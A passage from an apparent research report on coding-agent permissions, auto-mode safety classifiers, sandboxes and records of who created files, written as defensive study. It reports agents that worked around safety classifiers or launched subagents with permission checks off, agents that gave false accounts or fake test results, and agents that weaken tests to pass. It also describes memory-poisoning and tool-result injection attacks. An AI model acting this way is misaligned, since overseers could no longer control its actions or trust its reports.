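| Codex | Allowed | Asks | 120 | On, but the user can approve exceptions |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Asks | Refused | 75 | Off until the user turns it on |
| Cursor | Allowed | Allowed | None | On, but the user can approve exceptions |
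| Copilot in VS Code | Asks | Refused | 122 | Off until the user turns it on |

These defaults change quickly. When Zhong and colleagues compared the products, Claude Code asked before writing inside the project. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since 14 August, unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still lists Manual as the starting mode for Enterprise plans.

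Codex is the clearest example of a location-based rule. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the agent can edit files and run commands in its workspace without asking. In the example folder, the sandbox therefore treats the user's morning of edits to `billing.py` and the agent's three temporary files alike. The workspace also includes shared temporary directories such as `/tmp`, so the sandbox doesn't protect scratch files that the user's other programs or agents keep there.

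OpenAI takes recovery into account when it recommends a starting mode. If a folder is under version control, Codex suggests letting the agent write to it. Otherwise, it suggests read-only access. But this doesn't protect the uncommitted edits to `billing.py`.

Users can write finer rules in the beta system that OpenAI's *Permissions* describes. They assign "read", "write" or "deny" to a path, and the most specific path takes precedence. Setting `billing.py` to "read" would protect it from deletion but also stop the agent from fixing a bug in it, because "write" covers editing, renaming and deleting together. The rules have no field for a file's creator, so to protect their own files, users would have to list them in advance or keep them in a separate folder.

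### Protected folders inside the project

Both Codex and Claude Code protect a few places inside the project more strictly than the rest. Codex makes the `.git` folder, its own configuration folders (`.codex` and `.agents`), and everything in them read-only. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, and Zhong and colleagues warn that an agent can delete or overwrite it. Codex's restriction prevents that while the sandbox is on. It also protects the local copy of the colleague's `fix-login` branch, which is stored in `.git`, without identifying it as a colleague's work.

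Claude Code also protects `.git`, its own `.claude` folder, and the settings of several editors, shells and package managers. In Manual mode it asks before writing to them, and in auto mode it sends the write to the second model. Anthropic exempts one subfolder of `.claude`, where Claude keeps the git worktrees it has made for itself. This exemption is close to a creator-based rule, but it relies on a reserved location rather than a record of who created the files.

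Some deletions get a further check, which would have caught several of the home directory losses described earlier. Claude Code requires the user's confirmation before removing the home directory, the working directory or the top-level folders of the disk, even if the user has given standing permission or chosen the mode that skips almost every other check. In auto mode, the second model approves or blocks the removal instead.

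### Reading a file before overwriting it

An agent knows what is in a file it has just written, but it may not know what it would destroy by changing someone else's. Claude Code's built-in tools have long addressed this by requiring the agent to read an existing file before changing it. This protects other people's work without identifying whose work it is.

Anthropic has since relaxed the rule that a model must read a file before editing or overwriting it. The rule still applies to Claude Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older models. Newer models can edit or overwrite a file they have never read if reading it wouldn't have needed the user's permission, but they must still follow the rule for notebooks and for files they have read only in part.

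For edits, much of the protection comes from a different check. The edit tool replaces one exact piece of text with another, and it fails if the old text isn't in the file or, by default, if it appears more than once. Suppose Dana changes `billing.py` after the agent last read it. The agent can still correct a line elsewhere in the file if that line matches exactly. Dana's new lines stay as they are, and the tool's result includes a notice that the file contains other changes. The tool for writing whole files has no such check, so a newer model that uses it on a file it hasn't read can replace everything Dana wrote.

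### Undo for the agent's own edits

Claude Code can also reverse changes to files. According to Anthropic, the harness makes a checkpoint at each user prompt, and the user can later restore the files to that point. It keeps snapshots for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session and normally deletes them after about 30 days.

The checkpoints cover edits that Claude makes with its built-in file tools. They leave out changes made by shell commands, most edits by subagents, and usually the user's manual edits and edits from other sessions. Because the checkpoints track files rather than authors, they can still include a person's edits to a file that Claude has also edited.

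The largest gap is deletion, because agents usually delete files through the shell. If Claude overwrites `billing.py` with its writing tool, a checkpoint should be able to bring the morning's edits back. If it deletes `billing.py` with a shell command, the checkpoint doesn't record the change. (YoloFS closes this gap, because it covers changes from any command.)

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of the user's approvals with a second model, the classifier. Each action goes through up to three steps:

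1. The harness applies the user's own rules. It can block the action, ask the user or let it run. Auto mode ignores permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code, since the classifier would otherwise never review the most dangerous commands.
2. The harness approves reads, and edits that the built-in tools make inside the working directory. Anthropic reasons that users can review such edits through version control.
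3. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

Writes to protected folders go to the classifier even if the user has a rule allowing them.

The classifier first decides whether to allow or block an action without any reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this check and run immediately. If the first decision is to block, the classifier gets the same material again and reasons through it before making a final decision. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic launched auto mode, and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default.

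Anthropic's configuration guide sets an order of precedence for the rules. A few hard rules, mainly against sending private data elsewhere, apply whatever the user wants. The softer rules, including the creator-based ones, are overridden by a list of exceptions or by a user's specific request for the exact action.

At launch, the main creator-based rule blocked Claude from modifying shared resources or jobs it hadn't created. Anthropic has since added more specific rules. On a shared cluster, the classifier blocks commands that affect more than the resource the user named, such as a broad selection that would include other people's jobs. It also blocks connections to neighbouring containers or virtual machines that Claude didn't start.

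Anthropic has dropped a creator-based rule as well. By default, auto mode once allowed pushes only to the branch the user had started on, branches Claude had created and, for routine changes, the project's main branch. It now allows pushes to any branch in the repository unless the branch's name suggests that a push would publish or deploy something. An ordinary push adds commits to a branch without removing earlier ones, so pushing to the wrong branch does little damage. Auto mode still blocks force-pushes.

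### What the classifier can't see

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Claude Code removes everything the agent says about its actions, because the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision. One argument Anthropic had in mind was "this target is definitely agent-owned". The classifier therefore has to judge authorship from what the agent did.

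Claude Code also removes tool results from the classifier's input, since a web page or file may contain instructions that an attacker planted. When Anthropic left in the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the company's test set of overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

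Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of hiding the results. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up.

This also makes it harder for the classifier to recognize the agent's own work. Suppose the agent submits a job, the cluster returns the job number 48213, and an hour later the agent cancels job 48213. Auto mode permits Claude to delete jobs it created in the same session, but the classifier can't connect the cancellation to the submission because the number appeared only in the cluster's reply, which it doesn't see. If the agent had named the job in its own command, the classifier could match the two.

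Anthropic has started to fill such gaps with facts from the harness. The harness runs `git status` before a command that would discard uncommitted work, and gives the classifier the result. An administrator can also add a small program that attaches a note for the classifier to a tool's result. Such a program could pass on the number of each job the agent submits, which would let the classifier link the job to the agent.

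Some evidence suggests that this approach helps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, including the state of the git repository. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had held back some of the attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the rules to known cases. However, attacks are a different problem from careless deletion, and the test didn't measure mistakes about who created what.

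A similar gap exists when a command deletes a path stored in a variable whose value came from hidden output. The classifier blocks large deletions like these until the user names the path or Claude repeats the command with the path written out. The written path lets the classifier check what the command would delete, but it doesn't show who created those files.

Condensing a long session can affect the classifier as well as the agent. If a user says "don't push", the classifier treats this as a boundary, but it finds the boundary by rereading the conversation before each decision. If condensing removes the user's message, the classifier can lose the boundary.

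### The example folder again

Suppose the user types "clean this up" and the agent tries to delete each object with a shell command. The table compares what Codex's default sandbox does with how auto mode's written rules appear to apply.

| Object | Codex's sandbox | Auto mode's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The user's uncommitted edits | Allows | Block |
| The operator's configuration file | Allows | Block, unless git could restore it |
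| The agent's temporary files from this session | Allows | Allow |
| Local copy of the colleague's branch | Needs approval, because `.git` is read-only | Left to the classifier's judgement |
| The colleague's branch on the server | Needs approval, because the network is off | Block |
| The file of unknown origin | Allows | Block if it predates the session and git has no copy |

Auto mode comes much closer than Codex's sandbox to what a careful colleague would do, but each block depends on a model's judgement. Codex's sandbox is cruder and more predictable. Users can combine the two approaches, since Claude Code's own sandbox works alongside auto mode.

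Codex also has a reviewer model, but it covers different actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an optional mode in which a separate agent approves or denies requests to cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists as a limitation that the reviewer evaluates only those requests. If the agent deletes `billing.py` inside the workspace, the reviewer does not evaluate the deletion.

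### How often auto mode gets it wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the launch: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
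| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. A needless block usually does little harm, because Claude is told to look for a safer way and often finds one. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The 17% is the most relevant figure for this question, but it is based on about nine missed actions in 52 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they aren't random and don't include harm that nobody noticed.

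In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push. Better information about who made an object wouldn't directly correct these errors about consent.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip every check, but concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for those who review each action carefully. It therefore matters how many people review carefully.

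### How well people review an agent's actions

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of the prompts concern safe commands, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of them. OpenAI says Codex's reviewing agent, which doesn't get tired, approves around 99% of the requests it receives.

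An experiment that Anthropic published in August is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

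The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using both would have stopped 943. The other 110 got past both.

The testers also became less careful over time, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

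The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, so 13.6% may underestimate the rate in ordinary use. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default. But people could be several times more careful with their own projects and still do worse than the classifier. The study doesn't show how people or the classifier would handle a subtler case, such as a harmless-looking deletion of a colleague's file.

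Data from real sessions point the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

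These results are a problem for a rule that makes an agent ask about everything it didn't create. By the fiftieth question, the user may be approving with little thought. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests they pay more attention when an agent presents its work as a whole. They may reject a plan just because they want a different design, so the two figures don't directly compare how carefully users review each kind of request. Still, the difference gives some support to having an agent list all the files it is unsure about in one request, as Android apps can.

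Some experienced users already supervise agents more closely when other people's things are involved. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that use auto mode. Kai Zhou at the self-driving company Nuro uses it for all coding work but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Neither engineer's rule depends on whether an action stays inside the project folder. Anthropic chose these customers for its own blog, so they aren't a representative group.

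## How can an agent's system record who made an object?

Any rule about creators requires keeping track of who created each object. Auto mode's classifier has to infer this from the agent's commands, but a system could instead record each object's creator when the object first appears.

The table compares six places where a system could find or keep this information.

| Record | What it shows | Who could falsify it | What it misses |
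|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's memory of the session | What the agent did and why | The agent, or anyone whose text it reads | Steps that have left its context, and other people's edits |
| A creation record kept by the harness | Which files each tool call created or changed | Any program that can write to the record | Who made things before the record began |
| Version-control history | Each saved version, with an author's name | Anyone who can commit | Uncommitted and ignored files |
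| File metadata | An account, and the time of the last change | Programs running under that account | Which program made the file, and earlier authors |
| Kernel records | Which running program changed which file | An administrator | Why the program changed it |
| A separate layer that holds the agent's writes | Every change in the session, with the originals intact | An administrator | Changes on other machines |

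The agent's memory is the least reliable record of who made an object. Condensing a long session can erase that record, and the agent may then fill the gap with something untrue. Among the reports of incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied, 11% of those that describe the agent's reaction involve a false account of events. One agent generated fake test results.

Git's history lasts for years and covers everyone who commits. But the author's name is only a setting on the computer, so if an agent commits under Dana's settings, git records Dana as the author. The command `git blame` finds the last change to each line, but Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that it can't show whether a human, an AI or both made the change. Files the user has told git to ignore don't appear in the history, and Zhong and colleagues note that these are often the sensitive ones.

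The kernel, the core of the operating system, carries out every program's file operations. Unlike the owner field, it can distinguish the agent's shell from Dana's editor even when both run under Dana's account.

All of these records rely on somebody's honesty. Zhang acknowledges that an administrator with access to Agent libOS's database can alter its logs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found little reporting of records that reveal tampering. For careless deletions, though, completeness matters more than resistance to forgery, because the agent isn't trying to hide anything. An agent that gets a path wrong could still delete the log along with everything else, so the log should be kept somewhere the agent can't write.

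### A creation record in four steps

A harness can keep a basic creation record using fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change when the contents do. It also marks each file "agent", "other" or "mixed".

1. When the session starts, save the path and fingerprint of every file in the project, and mark them all "other".
2. Before each tool call, compare the files with the saved fingerprints. The agent wasn't running, so any change is somebody else's. Mark new files "other", change the mark on any altered "agent" file to "mixed", and save the new fingerprints.
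3. After each tool call, compare again. Mark new files "agent". If the call changed an older file, save its new fingerprint but leave its mark alone.
4. Before a deletion, run step 2, then find the real path of everything the command would remove. Let the command run if every file has the mark "agent". Otherwise, ask.

Suppose the agent writes a report, Dana adds two pages of notes, and Dana then tells the agent to "remove the files you made".

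| Time | Event | Fingerprint on disk | Saved fingerprint | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The session starts | No file | None | None |
| 09:10 | The agent writes `report.md` | a41 | a41 | agent |
| 09:40 | Dana adds two pages | 7c0 | a41 | agent |
| 10:00 | The agent tries to delete the file, and the harness runs step 2 | 7c0 | 7c0 | mixed |

The harness stops the deletion and prompts Dana to confirm it. If it kept a copy of the 09:10 version, it can show Dana the two pages that would be lost. If Dana had said "delete `report.md` and my notes in it", the harness could have treated that as permission.

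The harness needs to compare fingerprints before each call, not only before deletions. Suppose the agent corrects a spelling mistake in the report at 09:50. If the harness only saved a new fingerprint after the correction, that fingerprint would cover the whole file, including Dana's pages. At 10:00 the fingerprints would match, and the harness would let the agent delete Dana's notes as its own work. With the comparison in step 2, the harness marks the file as "mixed" at 09:50, and the file stays that way.

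If the agent edits `billing.py` with `sed -i`, the file's Unix owner can change, but the harness's mark on it doesn't, because the path was in the starting list. The record also survives when a long session is condensed, because the harness keeps it outside the model's context. An agent that no longer remembers which files it created can query the harness.

Renaming is a bigger problem. Suppose the agent moves `billing.py` to `old/billing.py`. There was no file at the new path, so step 3 marks the file "agent", and the agent can then delete Dana's work. The harness can catch this by comparing each new file's fingerprint with the saved ones and copying the mark if it finds a match. That fails if one command both moves and changes the file. A record kept by the kernel would include the rename.

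Timing can also cause errors in the record. If Dana saves a new file during a ten-minute run of a test suite, step 3 attributes the file to the agent. The kernel is again a better source, because it can identify which program wrote the file.

In step 4, the harness should treat a link as a separate object from the files it points to. An agent that made a link may remove it, but making the link doesn't entitle the agent to delete those files. If a deletion would follow the link and reach them, as with the Windows junctions, the harness has to check the mark on each file. It will have no marks for files outside the project, so it should ask about those.

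Using a log to grant permissions also means that any error in the log could cause an error in permissions. Zhang avoids this in Agent libOS by using logs only to explain what happened, never as permission. But a capability the agent received for the report at 09:10 would still let it delete the report at 10:00, unless the system withdrew that capability when Dana added the notes. The fingerprint check could trigger the withdrawal.

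### Mixed authorship, line by line

A report in which Dana corrected one comma gets the same mark, "mixed", as a report with two pages of Dana's notes. Several tools keep more detailed authorship records for code.

Git AI, an open-source extension to git that is now part of OpenAI, records the author of each line. After every edit or shell command by a supported agent, it compares the files with their previous state and credits new lines to the agent. It credits lines that change between the agent's runs to a human. Git AI attaches a note to each commit, listing which session wrote which lines and linking to the conversation. It doesn't try to detect AI-written code by its style, an approach its developers consider a mistake.

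These notes are hard to keep correct when developers rewrite history. A rebase, for example, replays commits on top of newer work and gives each one a new identifier, which would leave the notes attached to the old commits. Git AI handles this by going through the new commits in order and matching their lines to the original authors. It lists some operations it can't yet follow, including git's own command for moving a file. In June, Git AI (2026) fixed a gap in how it read file paths from the editor Cursor, and a bug that could leave notes on the wrong commits after several had been merged into one. Those are ordinary bugs, but a deletion rule that relied on the notes would have been exposed to the same errors.

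Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format, so that one tool can read another's records. It divides a file into ranges of lines and labels each range "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". To find who wrote line 50, a program takes three steps:

1. It uses `git blame` to find the commit that last changed the line.
2. It looks up the record for that commit and file.
3. It finds the range that contains the line.

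A range can also have a fingerprint, which lets a program recognize the code after someone moves it. A match shows that the text is the same, which is weak evidence of authorship if the line is short or common.

The format is still at an early stage. It lets implementers decide how to handle rebases and merges, and its own sample record would fail its published rules because it gives the version as "0.1.0" rather than "0.1". Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, listed it in April as something to assess rather than adopt.

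It also has limits as a basis for deletion rules. The label "human" doesn't show whether the lines are Dana's or a colleague's, so a program would have to get the name from git. "Mixed" covers both a person's edits to AI output and an AI's edits to a person's code. Cursor counts a deletion as a contribution, but the format describes lines in the new version of a file, where the deleted lines no longer exist. A harness meant to protect Dana's lines has to check the record before the edit.

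Other projects focus on making such records harder to forge. agentdiff signs each record of an agent's lines with a cryptographic key. The signature shows that someone with the key made the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record was accurate. If the key is on Dana's computer under Dana's account, the agent may be able to use it too.

In *Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers*, Morrison proposes adding signed lines to the commit message that separately name the person responsible, any automated program, and any AI that helped with the draft. The signature covers the tree hash, a fingerprint of all the project's files at that commit, instead of the commit's identifier. This is meant to let the attribution survive a rebase. It should work when the files end up the same, for example when someone combines several commits into one without changing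 the result. But a rebase onto a colleague's new work normally changes the project's files, so the old signature would no longer match.

Even a perfect record of who wrote each line would only partly settle how an agent should treat an object. Suppose the agent wrote a 40-line function, Dana fixed three of the lines, and someone now asks the agent to remove what it wrote. If it deletes its 37 lines and leaves Dana's three, the code won't run. The agent has to treat the function as a unit and tell Dana that removing it would also remove the fix. Similarly, a paragraph of prose may depend on one clause that someone else added.

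### Copies, generated files and subagents

So far the record shows who wrote a file, but nothing about where the contents came from. When an agent copies ten years of photographs, it creates every file on the new disk and none of the pictures. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), the web standard for provenance records, has terms for this. It describes the world with three types of thing:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a printed book.
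- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Editing a file is one.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. PROV uses the word for people and organisations as well as software.

Because an entity has fixed aspects, each version of Dana's report can be a separate entity. The history of the report then looks like this:

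| PROV relation | In the example |
|---|---|
| Generation | A tool call produces version 1, and an edit produces version 2 |
| Association | The coding agent is responsible for the tool call, and Dana for the edit |
| Delegation | The coding agent acts on Dana's behalf |
| Revision | Version 2 is a revised form of version 1 |

This file has no single creator, and there is no need to name one. The deletion would destroy version 2, which Dana produced by revising the agent's work.

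Revision is one form of derivation, the relation between an entity and an earlier one that influenced it. A copied photograph derives from the original, so a harness that recorded this relation could protect the copy after Dana erases the old disk.

Derivation is harder to establish than creation. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint while making a picture but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Similarly, a test run may read `billing.py` and write a log that contains none of Dana's work. The standard leaves others to decide when one thing derives from another. Matching fingerprints identifies exact copies, but not a photograph that the agent has resized.

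For a generated file, recording the command that made it is as useful as recording the author. If the agent compiled Dana's code, a record of the command and its inputs lets the harness check that the code needed to rebuild the program still exists before the program is deleted. If Dana wrote the build script and the agent only ran it, PROV can record the agent as responsible for the run and the script as the plan it followed. When an agent writes a script that writes code, Cursor recommends crediting the code to the agent and suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs.

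Delegation covers work by subagents. If the main agent starts one subagent to write tests and another to write documentation, both act on behalf of the main agent, which acts on behalf of Dana. It seems reasonable to let the main agent clean up after both, but not to let the subagents delete each other's files. The harness can enforce this rule only if it gives each subagent its own identity. Some tools are moving toward this. Git AI now captures subagents' transcripts, and Cursor's format can credit different line ranges from one conversation to different models.

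*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV standard to work that involves language models. It adds the AI agent as a type of PROV agent and records each use of a tool or model as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and produces a response, and the record links the tool's result to that call. A program can follow these links from a file back to the prompt that led to it. The prompt is evidence of what the file is for, so it could help a harness tell a report from test output.

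The researchers built the model into Flowcept, an open-source system for recording scientific computing. Developers add a marker to each tool's code, and Flowcept then records the tool's inputs and outputs. The researchers tested this on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of metal, sensors collect data, a physics program predicts the results of different settings, and an agent using GPT-4o picks which settings to use. That choice affects the next layer, so one bad decision can affect the whole part. An engineer can query the combined record for where an error began and which layers it reached.

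Souza and colleagues describe the evaluation as preliminary, and the live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. The evaluation shows that one record can hold all these steps, but it doesn't measure how often the record is complete. A printer with fixed sensors and a fixed sequence of steps is also much easier to record than a project folder that Dana can open in any editor.

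### Authorship in an agent's saved memory

Many agents save notes between sessions, and these notes are objects too. They can also serve as a kind of creation record if the agent writes down which files it made. If Dana explains the company's billing rules and the agent saves a summary, the agent created the note but Dana supplied the information in it.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that records who added each entry to an agent's memory and which earlier entries may have influenced it. Whoever adds an entry signs it with their own key, and the entry goes into a log that only grows. To delete an entry, the system adds a marker to the log, so the log still shows that the entry existed. For each new entry, the system also lists the earlier entries that were in the model's context, called parents, and gives each a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the new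 entry.

The purpose is security. An attacker can plant text on a web page, wait for the agent to summarise it, and let the summary cause harm weeks later. The agent's signature on the summary is valid, so a check of signatures finds nothing wrong. MemLineage therefore gives every entry a level, from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside material, and passes it on:

level of an entry = the highest level among its parents whose weight is above τ

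The threshold τ sets how much influence an entry must have to count. Before a sensitive action, such as sending money, the system checks the levels of the entries that influenced the action and can refuse to carry it out.

Ouyang and Hou tried three attacks in a scripted test, with these results:

| Defence | Entry from an unknown writer | Entry planted through the agent | Attack hidden in a summary |
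|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The scripts fixed the attacker's moves and the model's replies, so the table shows that the mechanism works as designed. Tests with live models are smaller but more realistic. GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage, though with so few trials the true rate under MemLineage could still be as high as 16%. In six banking tasks with a deliberately gullible agent, the attack succeeded every time without a defence or with signatures alone, and never with MemLineage.

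None of this tested deletion, but the same links would show that the billing summary came from Dana. A rule that let the agent delete anything it had signed would not account for that.

The results depend on the weights. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1. This misses nothing, but it makes almost everything a descendant of everything else. For a coding agent, every test file would descend from Dana's code. A second model can estimate the weights instead, but influence fades over a chain of summaries. In one of the paper's schedules, the first link weighs 0.9 and each later link weighs 30% less than the one before, so the fifth weighs 0.22. A system with a threshold of 0.3 would lose track of the source at the fifth link.

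If no parent passes the threshold, MemLineage treats the entry as trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge the risk and say users can have such entries treated as untrusted instead, though this causes more false alarms. For deletions, untrusted is the better default, because otherwise a gap in the evidence would lead the system to treat Dana's rules as the agent's own.

### Holding changes back until the user accepts them

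YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues' file system, makes it less urgent to know who made a file. It has three parts.

The researchers call the first "staging." The agent's commands run on what looks like an ordinary disk. When a command changes a file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and changes the copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but keeps the original. At the end, the user reviews the changes, and only the user can commit or discard them.

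YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. Later snapshots remain available, so the agent can also undo a mistaken return.

Undoing a change doesn't help if the agent has already read a password, so YoloFS also needs permissions. A user can set a file or folder to allow everything, allow reading only, ask before writing, ask before any access, or deny access. Users don't have to decide every permission in advance, because when a program reaches a path set to "ask", YoloFS pauses it, shows the user the path and the operation, and can save the answer for next time. The researchers call this progressive permission.

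YoloFS also keeps a journal of changes, which is a better creation record than the four-step version. Each entry includes what was at the path before, so the journal distinguishes a new file from a change to an existing one. It logs renames as renames, which closes the loophole with `old/billing.py`. It covers every program the agent runs, and the kernel keeps those programs separate from Dana's editor.

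Staging also affects the shared report. Dana can't add notes to a report that exists only in the agent's store, so a new file can't have two authors until Dana commits it. But if Dana edits an existing file, such as `billing.py`, while the agent works on a staged copy, committing that copy would overwrite Dana's edits. Zhong and colleagues leave merging parallel work to other systems, so Dana would have to notice the conflict during the review.

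The researchers first tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a destructive side effect. For instance, a cleanup script also deleted the project's README file, and a program for checking code style deleted source files. Some commands were readable scripts and others were compiled programs with no source code. The researchers didn't tell the agent to look for damage.

Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, failed 10 of the 11 tasks without YoloFS. In the eleventh, it decompiled the program and asked the user. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11. In the other three, it accepted the changes, which seemed to fit the task. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and Claude took this for a normal part of deployment. The originals were still safe because nobody had committed the changes.

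The projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a missing file is easy to spot. In a project with thousands of files, a harmful change could be missed in a long list of legitimate ones. It might help to use the journal to separate changes to files the agent made from changes to files that were already there.

The second test used 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file inside the project, outside it, or through a link.

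| | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions with about the same success rate, mainly because it never asked about files inside the project. Codex did as well on both measures with an ordinary sandbox, though Codex doesn't hold back changes inside the workspace. The interruption count leaves out the user's review at the end, and the simulated user approved everything. So the test shows that people would face fewer questions, but not that they would answer them better or read the final list carefully.

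YoloFS read and wrote large files about as fast as a normal Linux disk, and committing more than 100,000 files added only 3.5 seconds. But it runs only on Linux and covers only files, so it can't hold back the deletion of a virtual machine or a branch on a server.

### Objects older than the record

When any of these systems first runs, nearly everything in the project already exists. The four-step record marks it all "other". This protects `old_export.csv` but doesn't identify who made it. If the harness discards the record after each session, yesterday's temporary files are protected too.

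Keeping the record between sessions solves the second problem, provided the harness checks the fingerprints again at the start of each one. The agent can delete yesterday's temporary file if its fingerprint still matches, because a mismatch would mean somebody had edited it overnight. YoloFS would need a similar link between sessions, because once the user commits a file, it counts as an original in the next session.

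For files that predate every record, the harness can look for other evidence. Git may show who first committed a file, and a file whose name and format match the output of a known script probably came from that script. Such clues are less reliable than a logged tool call, and storing them under the mark "agent" would hide that difference. Cursor's label "unknown" lets the harness keep guesses separate from records. It also lets the harness ask the user about `old_export.csv` and save the answer, instead of asking again in every session.

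## Which objects need protection whoever made them?

The simplest creator-based rule lets an agent do anything with its own work and requires it to ask before touching anyone else's. Even if a harness had a perfect record of who created each object, this rule would give wrong answers, because who made an object often has little to do with what people use it for. An agent can write its own permission settings, the tests that check its code and the log of its actions, and the rule would let it change all of them. The rule would also make the agent ask before editing someone else's code, even when it had been told to fix that code.

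### Files that govern the agent

A harness reads the agent's permission settings and standing instructions from files. It may also run hooks, small programs that start at set moments, for example to check a tool call before it runs. The user or operator usually writes these files, so a creator-based rule normally protects them. But coding agents now write parts of their own harness and configuration, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out.

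Suppose Dana asks the agent to draft a list of commands it may run without asking. The agent writes `permissions.json`, and Dana reads and approves it. An hour later, the harness blocks a command that isn't on the list. The simplest rule would let the agent add the command because it created the file. But the list has force only because Dana approved it, and that approval didn't cover the new command.

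Adding a file can do as much damage as changing one. If the harness loads every hook in a certain folder, an agent could add a hook that approves everything without changing anyone else's file. Subagents raise the same problem, since an agent creates them and chooses their settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports cases in which the model, trying to finish the user's task, started subagents with permission checks turned off. Together with cases where it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, these made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored.

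*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an operator grants access to an agent with particular instructions and tools. If the agent then rewrites its instructions or installs a package that can do more, the agent that is running is no longer the one the operator approved. One proposed remedy is to tie the agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its whole configuration, so that any change cancels them until someone authorizes the agent again. The fingerprint would include the agent's memory, though, so even saving a note would cancel the credentials. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) proposes a narrower rule: a person should approve changes to permissions, network access, credentials, deployment or human review before they take effect, but the agent can still draft them.

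Systems in which an agent improves its own harness have similar limits, which apply regardless of who wrote the protected files. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), one agent studies records of past runs and rewrites parts of the harness. It can't change the records, the program that checks results or the model's settings. Otherwise it could raise its score by disabling the checker or switching to another model. *HarnessForge* (2026) lets an agent edit how the harness handles planning, tools and memory, but tests every version with the same evaluator.

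### Tests and graders

An agent whose code fails a test can fix the code or weaken the test, and the test passes either way. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents cheat when honest work can't succeed. They took 103 programming puzzles from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench and 349 repair tasks in real software projects from another, SWE-bench, and made two impossible versions of each:

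- The one-off version changes the expected answer in one test. If the test correctly required f(2) = 4, it now requires f(2) = 5.
- The conflicting version keeps the correct test and adds a false one beside it.

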